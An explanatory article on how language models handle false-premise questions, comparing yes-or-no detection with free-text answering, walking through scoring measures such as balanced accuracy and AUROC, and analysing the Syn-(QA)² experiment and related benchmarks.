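# Why detecting a false premise can be harder for language models than answering the question

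## False-premise questions and two ways to test a model on them

A false-premise question assumes something false. "When did Mark Zuckerberg found Google?" assumes that Zuckerberg founded Google, but Larry Page and Sergey Brin founded it in 1998, and Zuckerberg founded Facebook. People ask such questions by accident, mostly about subjects they know little about, and they now put many of them to language models. A model may accept the mistake or correct it. Researchers test for this in two ways. They can ask the model whether the question contains a false premise, or they can ask it the question and read the reply.

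A question's premise is whatever the question takes for granted. Linguists call this a "presupposition", and much of the machine-learning literature calls it an "assumption". The logicians Belnap and Steel defined it exactly, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* entry reports: a question presupposes a statement if and only if that statement has to be true for the question to have a true answer. The example question presupposes that Zuckerberg founded Google, because no date gives a true answer unless he did. Since he didn't, "Zuckerberg founded Google in 1998" is false, and so is the same sentence with any other year.

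This is also why answering with any date accepts the premise. "In 2004" is short for "Zuckerberg founded Google in 2004", and anyone who believes that must also believe that Zuckerberg founded Google. Even "I don't know" leaves the premise unchallenged. Premises are easy to accept because speakers present them as background, not as the point under discussion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Presupposition* (2011) shows how they survive when a statement becomes a question. "It's the knave that stole the tarts" and "Is it the knave that stole the tarts?" both presuppose that somebody stole some tarts. A listener who did not know about the theft will usually add it to the shared background and carry on, which philosophers call accommodation. This is usually sensible. Someone who hears "my sister is picking me up" does not ask for proof that the speaker has a sister. But the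 same habit leads to answering the Google question with a date.

A cooperative reply denies the premise instead. Belnap and Steel call this a corrective answer and do not count it among the question's direct answers. Kaplan (1978), in *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions*, called it a corrective indirect response. There is some evidence that people want such replies. Kim, Pavlick and colleagues (2021), in *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?*, found that users preferred an ideal system's explanations of what is wrong with a premise to the best replies that existing question-answering systems could offer.

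### Detection and generative answering

Detection is the task of saying whether a question contains a false premise. For example, a prompt might ask, "Does the question 'When did Mark Zuckerberg found Google?' contain a false assumption, yes or no?" The correct answer is "yes". For "When did Mark Zuckerberg found Facebook?", it is "no", because that question is sound, meaning that all its premises are true. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) use a similar prompt in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* and tell the model to output either "yes" or "no". Since the model doesn't have to say which premise is false or what the truth is, it can correctly answer "yes" for the wrong reason.

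In generative answering, the model receives only the question and replies in free text. If asked when Zuckerberg founded Google, it could acceptably answer, "Zuckerberg didn't found Google; Larry Page and Sergey Brin did, in 1998." Answering only "2004" or "1998" would be a failure, even though Google was founded in 1998, because neither answer corrects the false premise. If asked when Zuckerberg founded Facebook, the model should answer "2004" without disputing who founded it.

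Replies that correct a false premise without telling the user that anything was wrong, such as "Google dates from 1998, when Page and Brin set it up", can be hard to judge. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) uses a language model as the judge, with instructions to give 1 to a reply that challenges the premise "explicitly or implicitly" and 0 to one that continues as if the premise were true. It would probably give the Google reply a 1. The judge is also given the false premise and the correct information, so it does not have to find the error itself.

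Wang and colleagues use a finer scale. For a false-premise question, a reply scores 5 if it clearly identifies the false claim and explains why it is false, 3 if it doubts the claim or declines to answer without debunking anything, and 1 if it ignores or reinforces the error. For a sound question, a reply scores 1 if it invents a false premise and 5 if it just answers. The criteria for sound questions don't cover whether the answer is right, so a reply that dated Facebook to 1987 could still earn a 5. That is reasonable for measuring needless correction, but it means the score doesn't measure how well a model answers.

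The models tested in a 2024 experiment gave acceptable answers to questions more often than they correctly judged, yes or no, whether a question had a false premise. This is surprising because detection seems easier. It has only two possible outputs, so random guessing would be right half the time, but guessing could not produce a paragraph about Page and Brin. The detection prompt also warns that something may be wrong with the question, while a model answering freely has to notice the problem without a hint and then write a correction. Correcting a premise also seems to involve detecting that it is false, which would make detection only one part of the harder task.

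Experimenters can vary the prompt in both tasks. In few-shot prompting, they show the model a few solved examples before the test item. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its reasoning before answering.

### Scoring the yes and the no

Warning a model that something may be wrong can also make it too suspicious, so a score has to cover questions with true premises as well as false ones. Suppose a model takes the detection test on ten questions, arranged in five minimal pairs. The two questions in a minimal pair differ in one element, which here makes the premise true or false. The last column shows the probability the model assigns to "yes", and the model replies "yes" whenever that probability is above 0.5.

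| Question | Premise | Model's reply | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did Mark Zuckerberg found Google? | false | yes | 0.80 |
| When did Mark Zuckerberg found Facebook? | true | no | 0.10 |
| When did Marie Curie win the Nobel Prize in Literature? | false | yes | 0.55 |
| When did Marie Curie win the Nobel Prize in Chemistry? | true | yes | 0.60 |
| When did Neil Armstrong walk on Mars? | false | yes | 0.95 |
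| When did Neil Armstrong walk on the Moon? | true | no | 0.30 |
| When did Beethoven compose *Carmen*? | false | yes | 0.70 |
| When did Bizet compose *Carmen*? | true | yes | 0.65 |
| When did Norway join the European Union? | false | no | 0.40 |
| When did Sweden join the European Union? | true | no | 0.20 |

The hit rate is the share of false-premise questions that the model flags, which here is four of five, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound questions that it wrongly flags, which is two of five, or 40%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on the two kinds of question. The model is right on 80% of the false-premise questions and 60% of the sound ones, so its balanced accuracy is 70%.

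With five questions of each kind, plain accuracy would also be 70%. The two measures differ when one kind is more common. If a quarter of the questions have a false premise, a model that answers "no" to every question is 75% accurate without detecting any false premises. Its balanced accuracy is 50%, as it is for any model that always gives the same reply.

In three of the five pairs, the model gives both questions the same reply, which the averages don't show. Changing the decisive name or word, such as replacing Bizet with Beethoven as the composer of *Carmen*, did not change the output.

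AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the ranking of the probabilities, not on the yes-or-no answers. It is the chance that a randomly chosen false-premise question scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one; 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The table's five false-premise questions and five sound questions form 25 pairs. The false-premise question scores higher in 21 of them. The other four pairs arise because the Literature and Norway questions each score below the two sound questions at 0.60 and 0.65. AUROC is therefore 21/25, or 0.84.

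That is much better than you would expect from 70%, because of the cut-off. If the model says "yes" only above 0.68, it flags three false-premise questions and no sound ones, for a balanced accuracy of 80%. The probabilities and AUROC stay the same. A model could even put every question above 0.5, say "yes" to all of them, and score 50%, while still ranking them perfectly.

### Where the test questions come from

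Researchers either collect false-premise questions that people really asked or create their own. The best-known collection of real ones is *CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022), which takes its questions from ELI5 ("explain like I'm five"), a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations. Two annotators read each question with its most upvoted comment and judged whether the comment identified a false premise. A third annotator settled disagreements. The dataset has 8,466 labelled questions, 26% of which contain a false premise. In the test set, 751 of 3,004 questions (25%) contain one.

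A typical question is "How exactly is current stored in power plants?" The top comment explains that power plants don't store current. Many of the premises are less obvious. One user asked how martial artists can punch cement blocks without breaking a hand, and the reply was that the blocks are weak. The annotators recorded the false premise that the blocks are strong. By Belnap and Steel's definition, this is not a premise, because the question has a true answer, which is that the blocks are weak. Yu and colleagues knowingly use a broader definition, which covers whatever a speaker would normally expect everyone in the conversation to accept. They concede that whether somebody presupposes something is "inherently debatable".

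Yu and colleagues measured how well people detect false premises on CREPE using macro-F1, an average over the two labels that penalises both missing a label and overusing it. A perfect score is 100, and labelling every test question as sound scores 42.9. People who could search the web but could not see the top comment scored 70.9, while those who could see the comment scored 85.1. Yu and colleagues examined 44 errors from the first group and attributed 43% of them to inherent disagreement, either over what the question meant or presupposed, or over whether the false premise was important enough to need correcting. Some of a model's apparent errors on CREPE will reflect the same disagreement.

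Another weakness of a natural collection is that its false-premise questions and its sound ones are about different things. CREPE has less of this problem than some collections. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) points out that all its questions come from one forum, whereas in another benchmark, SelfAware, the answerable and unanswerable questions differ in genre and vocabulary. Still, when Yu and colleagues trained a classifier on the CREPE questions alone, with no evidence to check them against, it scored 66.9, compared with 47.8 for random guessing. They suspect a bias in how the questions are distributed, which a model can pick up on without checking any premise.

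Minimal pairs take most of that away. Annotators can write them by hand, as 20 annotators did for FalseQA, the dataset of *Won't Get Fooled Again* (2023). It has 2,365 pairs of false-premise and sound questions, and the two kinds of question have almost the same average length. A program can also produce minimal pairs by entity replacement. It starts from a true fact that links two things, such as a mother and her son, replaces one of the names, and fits both versions into the same question. Wang and colleagues give an example from Syn-(QA)², a dataset built this way: "Which year did Anne Frank give birth to Johann Wolfgang von Goethe?" Replacing Anne Frank with Goethe's actual mother, Catharina Elisabeth Textor, makes the question sound. This method takes little effort and gives a clean comparison, but it produces some questions that nobody would ask.

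Test sets of this kind are half false-premise questions by design, a much higher share than in real use. Wang and colleagues annotated 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, and found a false premise in about 13%. This figure is rough, since a sample of 100 is compatible with anything from about 8% to 21%. A second round of annotation also agreed with the first on 85% of the questions, so the annotators disagreed about more questions than they counted as having a false premise. Wang and colleagues discarded questions that they lacked the expertise to judge, and they expect higher rates in fields such as medicine and law, where lay users know less.

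Wang and colleagues compare their 13% with CREPE's 25% and Kim and colleagues' 21%, but the 21% measures something else. It is the share of *unanswerable* questions in Natural Questions, a dataset of Google searches, for which an unverifiable premise would explain why they can't be answered. Yu and colleagues estimate that fewer than 5% of all questions in that dataset have a false premise.

How much false alarms matter depends on how common false premises are. Suppose the imaginary model from the table gets 100 questions, 13 of them with a false premise. At a hit rate of 80%, it flags about 10 of the 13. At a false-alarm rate of 40%, it also flags about 35 of the 87 sound questions, so more than three in four of its warnings are false alarms.

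## The experiment in which models answered better than they detected

In *Syn-QA2*, Daswani, Sawant and Kim (2024) wanted to know how language models handle false premises about obscure facts, and did not set out to compare detection with answering. Earlier datasets took their questions from popular web searches, Reddit posts or human writers, so they had few questions about lesser-known people and places. They were also small. The largest test set among them, CREPE's, had 751 false-premise questions. Daswani and colleagues therefore used a program to generate 1,812 minimal pairs, including the Anne Frank question. They named the resulting dataset Syn-(QA)² after (QA)², an earlier dataset of naturally occurring questions with doubtful premises.

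The researchers used detection as their main test because (QA)² had found that detection scores correlate well with how acceptable people find a model's free-text answers. They also graded answers to 200 questions by hand, and two models did better at answering than at detection. Both models date from 2023, so the result describes what models could do then.

### Building the question pairs

The dataset has 1,165 single-hop pairs of questions, in which each question depends on one fact. The facts come from Wikidata, a public database that stores them as triples, each made up of a relation and the two things it links. One triple records that Imran Khan, an Indian film actor, is a relative of the film star Aamir Khan, his uncle. The program searched for a similar person to replace Imran Khan and chose Ranbir Kapoor, another Indian film actor. It then put each name into a template, which produced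 a sound question, "What is the familial connection between Imran Khan and Aamir Khan?", and a false-premise question with Ranbir Kapoor's name in place of Imran Khan's.

To measure similarity, the program counted how many Wikidata properties two people shared, from a list of eight that included occupation, place of birth, education and awards. If nobody shared at least three, it skipped the triple. Choosing similar people makes the test harder to pass by judging plausibility alone. A question about the familial connection between Julius Caesar and Aamir Khan looks wrong, whereas two Bollywood actors could easily be related.

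Daswani and colleagues chose 21 relations and sampled 200 pairs of names for each, or 4,200 triples. Fewer than half had a close enough substitute, which left 1,953 candidate question pairs. The researchers checked these by hand and removed 788, or 40%, because the swap had not made the premise false. One likely reason is that the similarity measure favors substitutes for which the premise is also true. For example, if two people count as similar partly because they went to the same university, replacing one with the other in a question about that university leaves the premise true.

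Some of the remaining labels may be wrong. Daswani and colleagues acknowledge that few sources state that two people are *not* related, so an annotator usually has to infer it from the lack of any mention of a relationship. Ambiguous names are a smaller problem, and they affect the sound questions. A model that took Imran Khan to be the former prime minister of Pakistan would flag the sound question, and this would count as an error.

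The other 647 pairs are multi-hop, meaning that the question combines several facts. *MultiHoax* (Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi, 2025) includes a false-premise question of this kind, which asks which Iranian wrestler won gold at 125 kg at the first Olympics where Zahra Nemati carried the flag. The reader has to work out that those were the 2016 Games and then establish that no Iranian won that weight class there.

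Daswani and colleagues made their multi-hop pairs from HotpotQA, a dataset that supplies each question with the Wikipedia articles needed to answer it and several irrelevant ones as distractors. Where a question contained the title of a needed article, a program replaced it with the title of the distractor that shared the most Wikipedia categories with that article. In one case it matched Roger O. Egeberg with Steven K. Galson. Both are in "American public health doctors", but also in "Articles with ISNI identifiers", a maintenance category unrelated to their work. A manual check then removed pairs that were nonsensical or whose premises were still true, leaving 647 of the 893 candidates.

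Shafiei and colleagues object that such swaps leave it unclear whether a premise is false or only impossible to verify, and that the wording can be unnatural. The manual check partly answers the first objection. The second is harder to dismiss, because a model that lacks the relevant fact could still use the odd wording to flag the premise as false.

### Detection scores

Daswani and colleagues tested five models on detection: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM-2 and Flan-T5-XXL, and a compressed version of Meta's Llama-2-70B. The prompt gave the question in quotation marks, followed by "Answer yes if this question contains any false premises, answer no otherwise." They tested the models with no worked examples, with four, and with the same four plus a short rationale for each, which they call chain of thought. The table gives the percentage of correct replies.

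| Model | Single-hop: no examples | Single-hop: four examples | Single-hop: with rationales | Multi-hop: no examples | Multi-hop: four examples | Multi-hop: with rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 50 | 60 | 56 | 62 | 67 | 65 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51 | 62 | 58 | 62 | 46 | 48 |
| Llama-2-70B | 40 | 50 | 50 | 37 | 50 | 50 |
| PaLM-2 | 29 | 40 | 38 | 27 | 14 | 14 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 0 | 49 | 50 | 0 | 48 | 50 |

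Always giving the same answer would score 50%. The best scores are GPT-3.5's 62% on single-hop questions and GPT-4's 67% on multi-hop questions. All other scores with examples are closer to 50% or below it.

Three of the models clearly favoured one reply, whatever the question. Flan-T5 was heavily biased towards "No", PaLM-2 leaned the same way less strongly, and Llama-2 usually answered "Yes". With four examples, Llama-2 and Flan-T5 therefore had almost the same accuracy, even though Llama-2 flagged most of both the false-premise and the sound questions and Flan-T5 flagged few of either.

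A preference for "No" cannot explain PaLM-2's 14%, because it cannot by itself push accuracy below 50% on a balanced test. Daswani and colleagues don't give another explanation. Perhaps many of PaLM-2's replies contained no usable label and counted as errors. Flan-T5 similarly scored 0 without examples because it mostly failed to produce a valid label. If every label PaLM-2 gave was "No", a score of 14% would mean that it labeled only 28% of the questions.

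Adding rationales made no substantial difference, but this was a weak test of chain-of-thought prompting. The prompt told the models to answer yes or no first and explain afterwards, and the worked examples followed that order. A language model writes its reply in order, so a rationale that comes after the answer can't affect that answer. The models might have done better if they had listed the premises and checked each one before answering.

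The examples were also a poor match for the test. The two examples with false premises were about when Julius Caesar conquered Australia and what colour the "invisible cloak" in *Harry Potter* is. The false premise about Caesar is far easier to spot than the one about Ranbir Kapoor and Aamir Khan, and it could lead a model to answer "yes" only when a question is absurd. The cloak is also an odd choice because the first *Harry Potter* book describes it as silvery grey.

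Search results helped more than anything in the table. Daswani and colleagues gave GPT-4 web results through FreshPrompt, a method that inserts retrieved text into the prompt. The test was small, with 120 pairs from each dataset, and cost about $100. GPT-4 scored 77% on single-hop questions and 76% on multi-hop ones, which they estimated as a gain of about 12.5 percentage points over plain examples. Missing facts therefore explain some of the errors, though GPT-4 still got almost a quarter of the questions wrong.

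Obscurity also seems to affect detection. GPT-4 detected false premises with 74% accuracy on the natural questions of (QA)², compared with 60% and 67% on the synthetic sets. Llama-2 scored 49% on (QA)² and was just as biased toward answering "Yes" as on the synthetic sets.

### Grading the answers by hand

For the generative test, Daswani and colleagues took 100 questions from each dataset, half with a false premise and half without. They gave the questions, along with four worked examples, to GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B, the best commercial and open models they had tested. Two of the three authors then judged whether each reply was acceptable. The next table compares the results with the models' detection scores when they were also given four examples.

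| Model and questions | Correct detection | Acceptable answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, single-hop | 60% | 89% |
| GPT-4, multi-hop | 67% | 66% |
| Llama-2-70B, single-hop | 50% | 79% |
| Llama-2-70B, multi-hop | 50% | 52% |

Daswani and colleagues write that the models performed better on generative answering than on detection, and call this surprising. In the raw scores, the difference comes entirely from single-hop questions, where both models scored 29 points higher on answering. On multi-hop questions, the answering and detection scores are practically equal.

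A hundred questions are enough to establish a difference of 29 points. GPT-4's 89% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 81% to 94%, and Llama-2's 79% with roughly 70% to 86%, both well above the detection scores. But a hundred are too few to settle the multi-hop comparison, because GPT-4's 66% could reflect a true rate from 56% to 75%. Its multi-hop answers may be somewhat better or worse than its detection.

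### Correcting for guessing

The two columns don't start from the same place, since guessing earns half the marks in detection and next to nothing in free text. Suppose that a model can tell whether the premise is false for a share *k* of the questions and guesses on the rest. It gets all of the first group right and half of the others, so its accuracy is

*a* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, which gives *k* = 2*a* − 1.

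By this calculation, the model with the best single-hop detection score, 62%, knew whether the premise was false for 24% of the questions. The best multi-hop score, 67%, corresponds to 34%. GPT-4's 60% on single-hop questions drops to 20%, and both of Llama-2's scores drop to zero.

The formula 2*a* − 1 still works if the model favors one answer when it guesses. On a balanced test, 2*a* − 1 equals the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. A model that says "yes" whenever it is unsure raises both rates equally, so the difference doesn't change.

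If guessing doesn't raise scores on free-text answers, only the detection scores need this correction, and the finding looks much stronger. On single-hop questions, GPT-4 scores 89% on answering and 20% on detection after the correction, while Llama-2 scores 79% and zero. A gap now appears on multi-hop questions too, where GPT-4 scores 66% on answering and 34% on detection, and Llama-2 scores 52% and zero.

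But a model can score points in free text without any relevant knowledge if it gives every question the same kind of reply. A model that always replied "I don't believe that's true" might be marked right on all 50 false-premise questions and wrong on all 50 sound ones, for a score of 50%. Llama-2 answered "Yes" so often in detection that a similar habit in its free-text answers is plausible, and its 52% on multi-hop questions is close to the score such a habit would get. Daswani and colleagues report one score per model and dataset, combining both kinds of question, so the scores can't rule this out.

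A single habit could not produce the results of either Llama-2 or GPT-4 on the 100 single-hop questions, half of which were sound and half of which had false premises. Llama-2 gave 21 unacceptable answers. Even if all 21 were to questions of one kind, it must have answered the other 29 of that kind acceptably. GPT-4 gave only 11 unacceptable answers, so it answered at least 39 of the 50 questions of each kind acceptably.

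The harshest adjustment assumes that guessing would get half the answers right, as it would in detection. GPT-4 then scores 78% on single-hop answers and 20% on detection, while Llama-2 scores 58% and zero. On multi-hop questions, GPT-4 scores 32% on answers and 34% on detection, while Llama-2 scores 4% and zero. The single-hop result therefore holds under any reasonable assumption about guessing, but the multi-hop result depends on the assumption.

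The word "known" also overstates what the formula measures. The imaginary model in the earlier table of ten questions would score only 40%, although its probabilities ranked the two kinds of question quite well. Similarly, Llama-2's zero means only that its yes-or-no replies contained no information about the premise, and its underlying probabilities might still have contained some.

### Other differences between the two tests

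Besides guessing, the tests differ in the questions they cover. The detection scores cover all 3,624 questions in the dataset, whereas the answer scores cover only 200, and Daswani and colleagues don't explain how they chose them. If those 200 were easier than the rest, that could account for part of the gap, though they would have to be much easier to account for all 29 points. Scoring detection on the same 200 questions would have shown whether the selection mattered. It would also have shown how often a model corrected a premise in its answer after failing to flag it in detection, which is the most interesting case and can't be worked out from separate averages.

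The standard of success also differed, because detection required a particular word while a human judge could accept many different replies. For example, a model that answers the question about Ranbir Kapoor and Aamir Khan with "They aren't related" has given an acceptable answer. Asked whether the question contains a false premise, the same model might say "no", because the question can be read as asking how the two are related, if at all. The model would have the fact right and disagree only about what the question assumes. Other questions leave less room for this disagreement. The one about Anne Frank and Goethe clearly assumes that she gave birth to him.

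The worked examples may also have helped the answers. Daswani and colleagues print the examples they used for detection but not those for answering. If some of the answering examples showed a false premise and a good correction, the model was warned in both tests that premises could be false, which would remove one reason to expect detection to be easier.

Another difference favours detection, which makes the result more impressive. To answer the sound question about Imran Khan, a model has to say that Aamir Khan is his uncle, while to pass the detection test it only has to say "no". If the judges rejected wrong answers to sound questions, as "acceptable" suggests, the models did better in free text even though they had to know more facts to do well there.

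A bigger limitation is that only two models were given both tests, and Llama-2 gave nearly the same reply to everything in the detection test. Its detection score mainly reflects that bias, so it isn't a good measure of how hard the premises were to judge. The evidence that a model finds it harder to detect false premises than to answer the questions therefore comes largely from GPT-4's single-hop scores. Daswani and colleagues suspect that detection is harder because the prompt puts one question inside another.

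### Multi-hop questions were harder to answer but not to detect

GPT-4's rate of acceptable answers fell from 89% on single-hop questions to 66% on multi-hop ones, while its accuracy at detecting false premises rose from 60% to 67%. This suggests that the two tasks draw on different abilities. If detecting the false premise were simply the first stage of answering, whatever made the multi-hop questions harder would probably have lowered both scores.

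Sound questions, which have no false premise, may explain much of this. To answer a sound multi-hop question, a model has to find and combine several facts, and it can fail at any step. In the detection task, it can classify the same question correctly without finding the answer, as long as nothing in the question looks false. So one set of questions can be much harder to answer than another without being harder to judge.

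The two datasets also differ in how the program chose the false names. A distractor from HotpotQA may fit its new question worse than a substitute who shares at least three Wikidata properties with the original. If the swap left the question awkward or implausible, GPT-4 could have flagged it without checking any facts. That would raise its detection score on multi-hop questions without helping it much to answer them.

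The other models add little evidence about the pattern seen in GPT-4. Llama-2's answers also got worse, by 27 points, but its detection score was already about what it would get by giving the same reply every time, so it could hardly fall further. GPT-3.5 was not tested on answering, and its detection results depended on the prompt. It scored 11 points higher on multi-hop questions than on single-hop ones when given no examples, but 16 points lower when given four.

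The pattern also limits the case for using detection as the main test. The correlation found in the (QA)² study can hold across models, and it holds here insofar as GPT-4 beats Llama-2 on both tests. But someone who saw only GPT-4's detection scores would conclude that it handles multi-hop questions better than single-hop ones, when it actually answers the single-hop ones better.

### A partial repeat on newer models

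Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison on newer models with human judges and a separate score for each task. The closest results come from Wang and colleagues, who ran five models on 300 single-hop pairs from Syn-(QA)². In one condition, the model just answered the question. In another, it first said yes or no to whether the question contained a false premise. If it said "yes", the researchers told it that the question did contain one and asked it to explain what was wrong. If it said "no", it answered as usual.

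A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored the final replies on Wang and colleagues' five-point scale. The table shows the percentage of replies that scored 4 or 5 when the models had no outside evidence. Replies got these scores if they clearly corrected a false premise or didn't really dispute a true one.

| Model | Direct answer: false premise | Direct answer: sound | Yes/no step first: false premise | Yes/no step first: sound |
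|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76 | 91 | 88 | 49 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73 | 51 | 90 | 0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 60 | 56 | 90 | 0 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 65 | 36 | 84 | 0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 44 | 25 | 92 | 0 |

The yes/no step made every model better at correcting false premises but much more likely to dispute true ones. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model far newer than GPT-4, gained 12 points on false-premise questions and lost about 42 on sound ones, so its average fell by about 15. The four smaller models disputed nearly every sound question, so they must have answered "yes" to almost everything, much as Llama-2 did.

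On average across the two kinds of question, direct answers were better than detection for every model except Gemma. Gemma's direct replies to sound questions often expressed doubt without either answering or rejecting the question, which lowered its score. When Wang and colleagues supplied four retrieved Wikipedia passages with each question, direct answers were better for all five models, though by only three points for Gemma.

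This supports the 2024 finding only indirectly, because the scores are for the final replies and the accuracy of the yes/no step has to be inferred from them. A model that wrongly answers "no" can still correct the premise in its final reply, but one that wrongly answers "yes" has to explain an error that isn't there, so the procedure penalizes false alarms more than misses. The yes/no prompt also told the model to use the evidence even when there was none, which might have encouraged it to reject whatever it couldn't confirm. Llama-3 flatly disputed 46% of sound questions when given the four passages, down from 97% without them.

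Answering was easier than in 2024 because the scores for sound questions did not depend on whether the answer was correct. Gemini 3 Flash also judged its own replies, though its scores agreed well with those of three human annotators on a sample from Syn-(QA)² and two other datasets.

The result does not hold for every kind of false-premise question. *KG-FPQ* (2024) found almost all the models it tested less accurate in free text than at explicit judgement, and *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) found a large gap in the same direction on faulty science problems.

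## The explanation from a question inside a question

Daswani and colleagues suggest that detection is hard because the prompt puts one question inside another. For example, the yes-or-no question "Does the question 'When did Mark Zuckerberg found Google?' contain a false assumption?" has a "when" question inside it. They think language models may handle this structure badly in general, perhaps because people in the training data mostly ask questions to find something out and seldom ask questions about questions. They left testing this idea to future work.

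(QA)² reports an earlier attempt to improve answers by splitting the job into smaller tasks, one of which was detecting false premises, and this helped little. The same explanation would also explain that result, since splitting up a job doesn't help if one of the parts is harder than the whole.

Taken literally, "a question inside a question" is too broad, because it also covers everyday questions like "Do you know when Zuckerberg founded Facebook?" The helpful reply is "2004", which answers the inner question and mostly ignores the outer one. In a detection prompt, nobody is asking the inner question. It is there to be examined, like a word that someone asks you to spell. If models have learned from everyday nested questions to answer the inner one, that habit would give the wrong kind of response in detection.

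The outer part of the prompt need not be a question. Daswani and colleagues include prompts that quote the question first and ask about it in a separate sentence. The prompt in their own experiment did this and ended with an instruction. So their hypothesis amounts to the claim that models have trouble judging a quoted question. They are guessing that such prompts are rare in training data, since they didn't count them. But websites for English learners, for example, have many posts asking whether a quoted question is correct.

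### What the detection prompt demands

To correctly answer "yes" to the Google prompt, a model has to do roughly five things. It may not do them one after another, and it could well merge some of them, but it can fail at each one separately.

| Step | In the Google example | Does answering freely need it too? |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the inner question as an object | Take "When did Mark Zuckerberg found Google?" as the thing to examine | No |
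| Hold back from answering it | Don't reply "1998" | No |
| Recover the premise | Work out that the question assumes Zuckerberg founded Google | Yes, at least implicitly |
| Check the premise | Recall that Page and Brin founded Google | Yes, if the premise is false |
| Turn the result into a label | The premise is false, so reply "yes" | No |

A model may find it easier to recover and check the premise when it is answering freely. A model that recalls Google's founding date is likely to recall the founders too, and their names contradict the question. It can then write a correction without stating the premise. Detection doesn't require the date, so the model may not encounter the contradiction. A model can also answer a sound question without checking its premise. Detection always requires that check, because "no" is correct only if nothing in the question is false.

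These shared steps are difficult even without nesting. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) tested reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before replying, on queries about health, science and general knowledge. The models failed to challenge 26–42% of the false premises, and their accuracy was only 2–11% higher than that of models without reasoning. So a model that had no trouble with quoted questions could still miss many false premises.

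Turning the result into a label is awkward because "yes" means that the premise is false and "no" means that it is true. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of a model making a mistake with a similar reversal. When asked, "Is it true that you are not aware of your own existence?", Qwen3-32B reasoned that it had no subjective experience, which would make the answer "yes", but then came to a negative conclusion. That prompt contains no quoted question, so this kind of mistake doesn't depend on nesting. "Is it false that Zuckerberg founded Google?" also has no inner question, but it has the same reversal as the detection prompt.

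That leaves treating the question as an object and holding back from answering it as the two demands that nesting itself adds.

### The check on Flan-T5

Daswani and colleagues support their hypothesis with one observation. Flan-T5-XXL always answered "No" to trivial questions such as "Is {Q} a question?", where {Q} stands for a question. The model needs no facts about Google or anything else to answer these correctly, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the wrong answers.

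But Flan-T5 was also heavily biased towards "No" in the detection test, and that bias would produce the same answer here as trouble with nested questions. To separate the two explanations, the researchers could have asked an equally easy question that has no question inside it and whose correct answer is "Yes", such as "Is Paris in France?" If Flan-T5 had answered "No", the bias would be the likely cause. If it had answered "Yes", the next test could be a quoted statement: "Is 'Paris is in France' a statement?" A wrong answer there would mean that the model has trouble with quoted language in general, not just quoted questions.

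The model's probabilities would help too. Suppose "Yes" gets a probability of 0.3 when {Q} is a question and 0.05 when it is a statement. The model would still output "No" both times, but the difference in probability would clearly show that it distinguishes questions from statements.

Even a clean result would apply only to Flan-T5, and nobody graded that model's free-text answers. The gap we need to explain is mainly in GPT-4's results, and it would be surprising if GPT-4 couldn't recognise a quoted question as a question.

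The claim about rare training data has limited support. If the form of the prompt is unfamiliar, examples of it should help, and four examples did raise GPT-4's single-hop detection score, though the score stayed far below its answering score. *Won't Get Fooled Again* reports that models can learn to tell false-premise questions from sound ones with a moderate amount of training data (its training set has 1,187 pairs). But this kind of training also teaches a model which labels to use and what counts as a false premise, so the improvement may not come from familiarity with quoted questions.

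### Asking a model and measuring it

Research on grammar offers better evidence, because researchers can compare a model's answers about a sentence with the probability it gives that sentence. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and multiplying the probabilities of the words in a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence. Researchers can therefore check whether a model gives "Every child has studied" a higher probability than "Every child have studied" without asking it anything. They can also ask the model whether a sentence is good English, which requires a metalinguistic judgement, or a judgement about a piece of language.

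Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the two methods on four tasks.

| Task | Material | What they measured | What they asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | 384 simple factual sentences and 222 news items | Probability of the true last word | Which word is most likely to come next |
| Word comparison | 395 pairs, such as "The archer released the arrow/interview" | Which last word is more probable | Which of the two words is more likely |
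| Sentence judgement | 735 pairs, one sentence grammatical and one not | Which sentence is more probable | Whether one sentence, shown alone, is good English |
| Sentence comparison | The same 735 pairs | The same | Which of two sentences, shown together, is better |

They phrased each request in three ways. The simplest put a short question right before the sentence. Another gave an instruction to a "helpful writing assistant". The most complex put the sentence first and the question after it, which left the sentence furthest from the point where the model had to answer. The detection prompt of Daswani and colleagues uses this order too. The six models were small or old by today's standards: three versions of Flan-T5, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series.

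Measuring nearly always gave the best results. Models' answers also correlated less with the measurements as the task moved away from predicting the next word and the prompt became less direct. However, the smallest Flan-T5 predicted words best when given the instruction, and the largest did relatively well with the most complex prompt, as did the two newer OpenAI models on word comparison. In a small trial in Chinese with one of those two models, asking did clearly better than measuring on sentence comparison, with about 80% correct against 60%. Hu and Levy suspect that the extra Chinese text in the prompt helped the model, which OpenAI had optimised for English.

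For sentence judgement, the scoring was harder on asking the model than on measuring sentence probabilities directly. The direct measurement counted as correct if the grammatical sentence was more probable than its ungrammatical partner. When asked, the model had to prefer "yes" for the grammatical sentence and "no" for the other. As in the earlier table of ten questions, a model could give "yes" a higher probability for the grammatical sentence and still fail because it preferred the same label for both. Some of the deficit may therefore come from a preference for one label.

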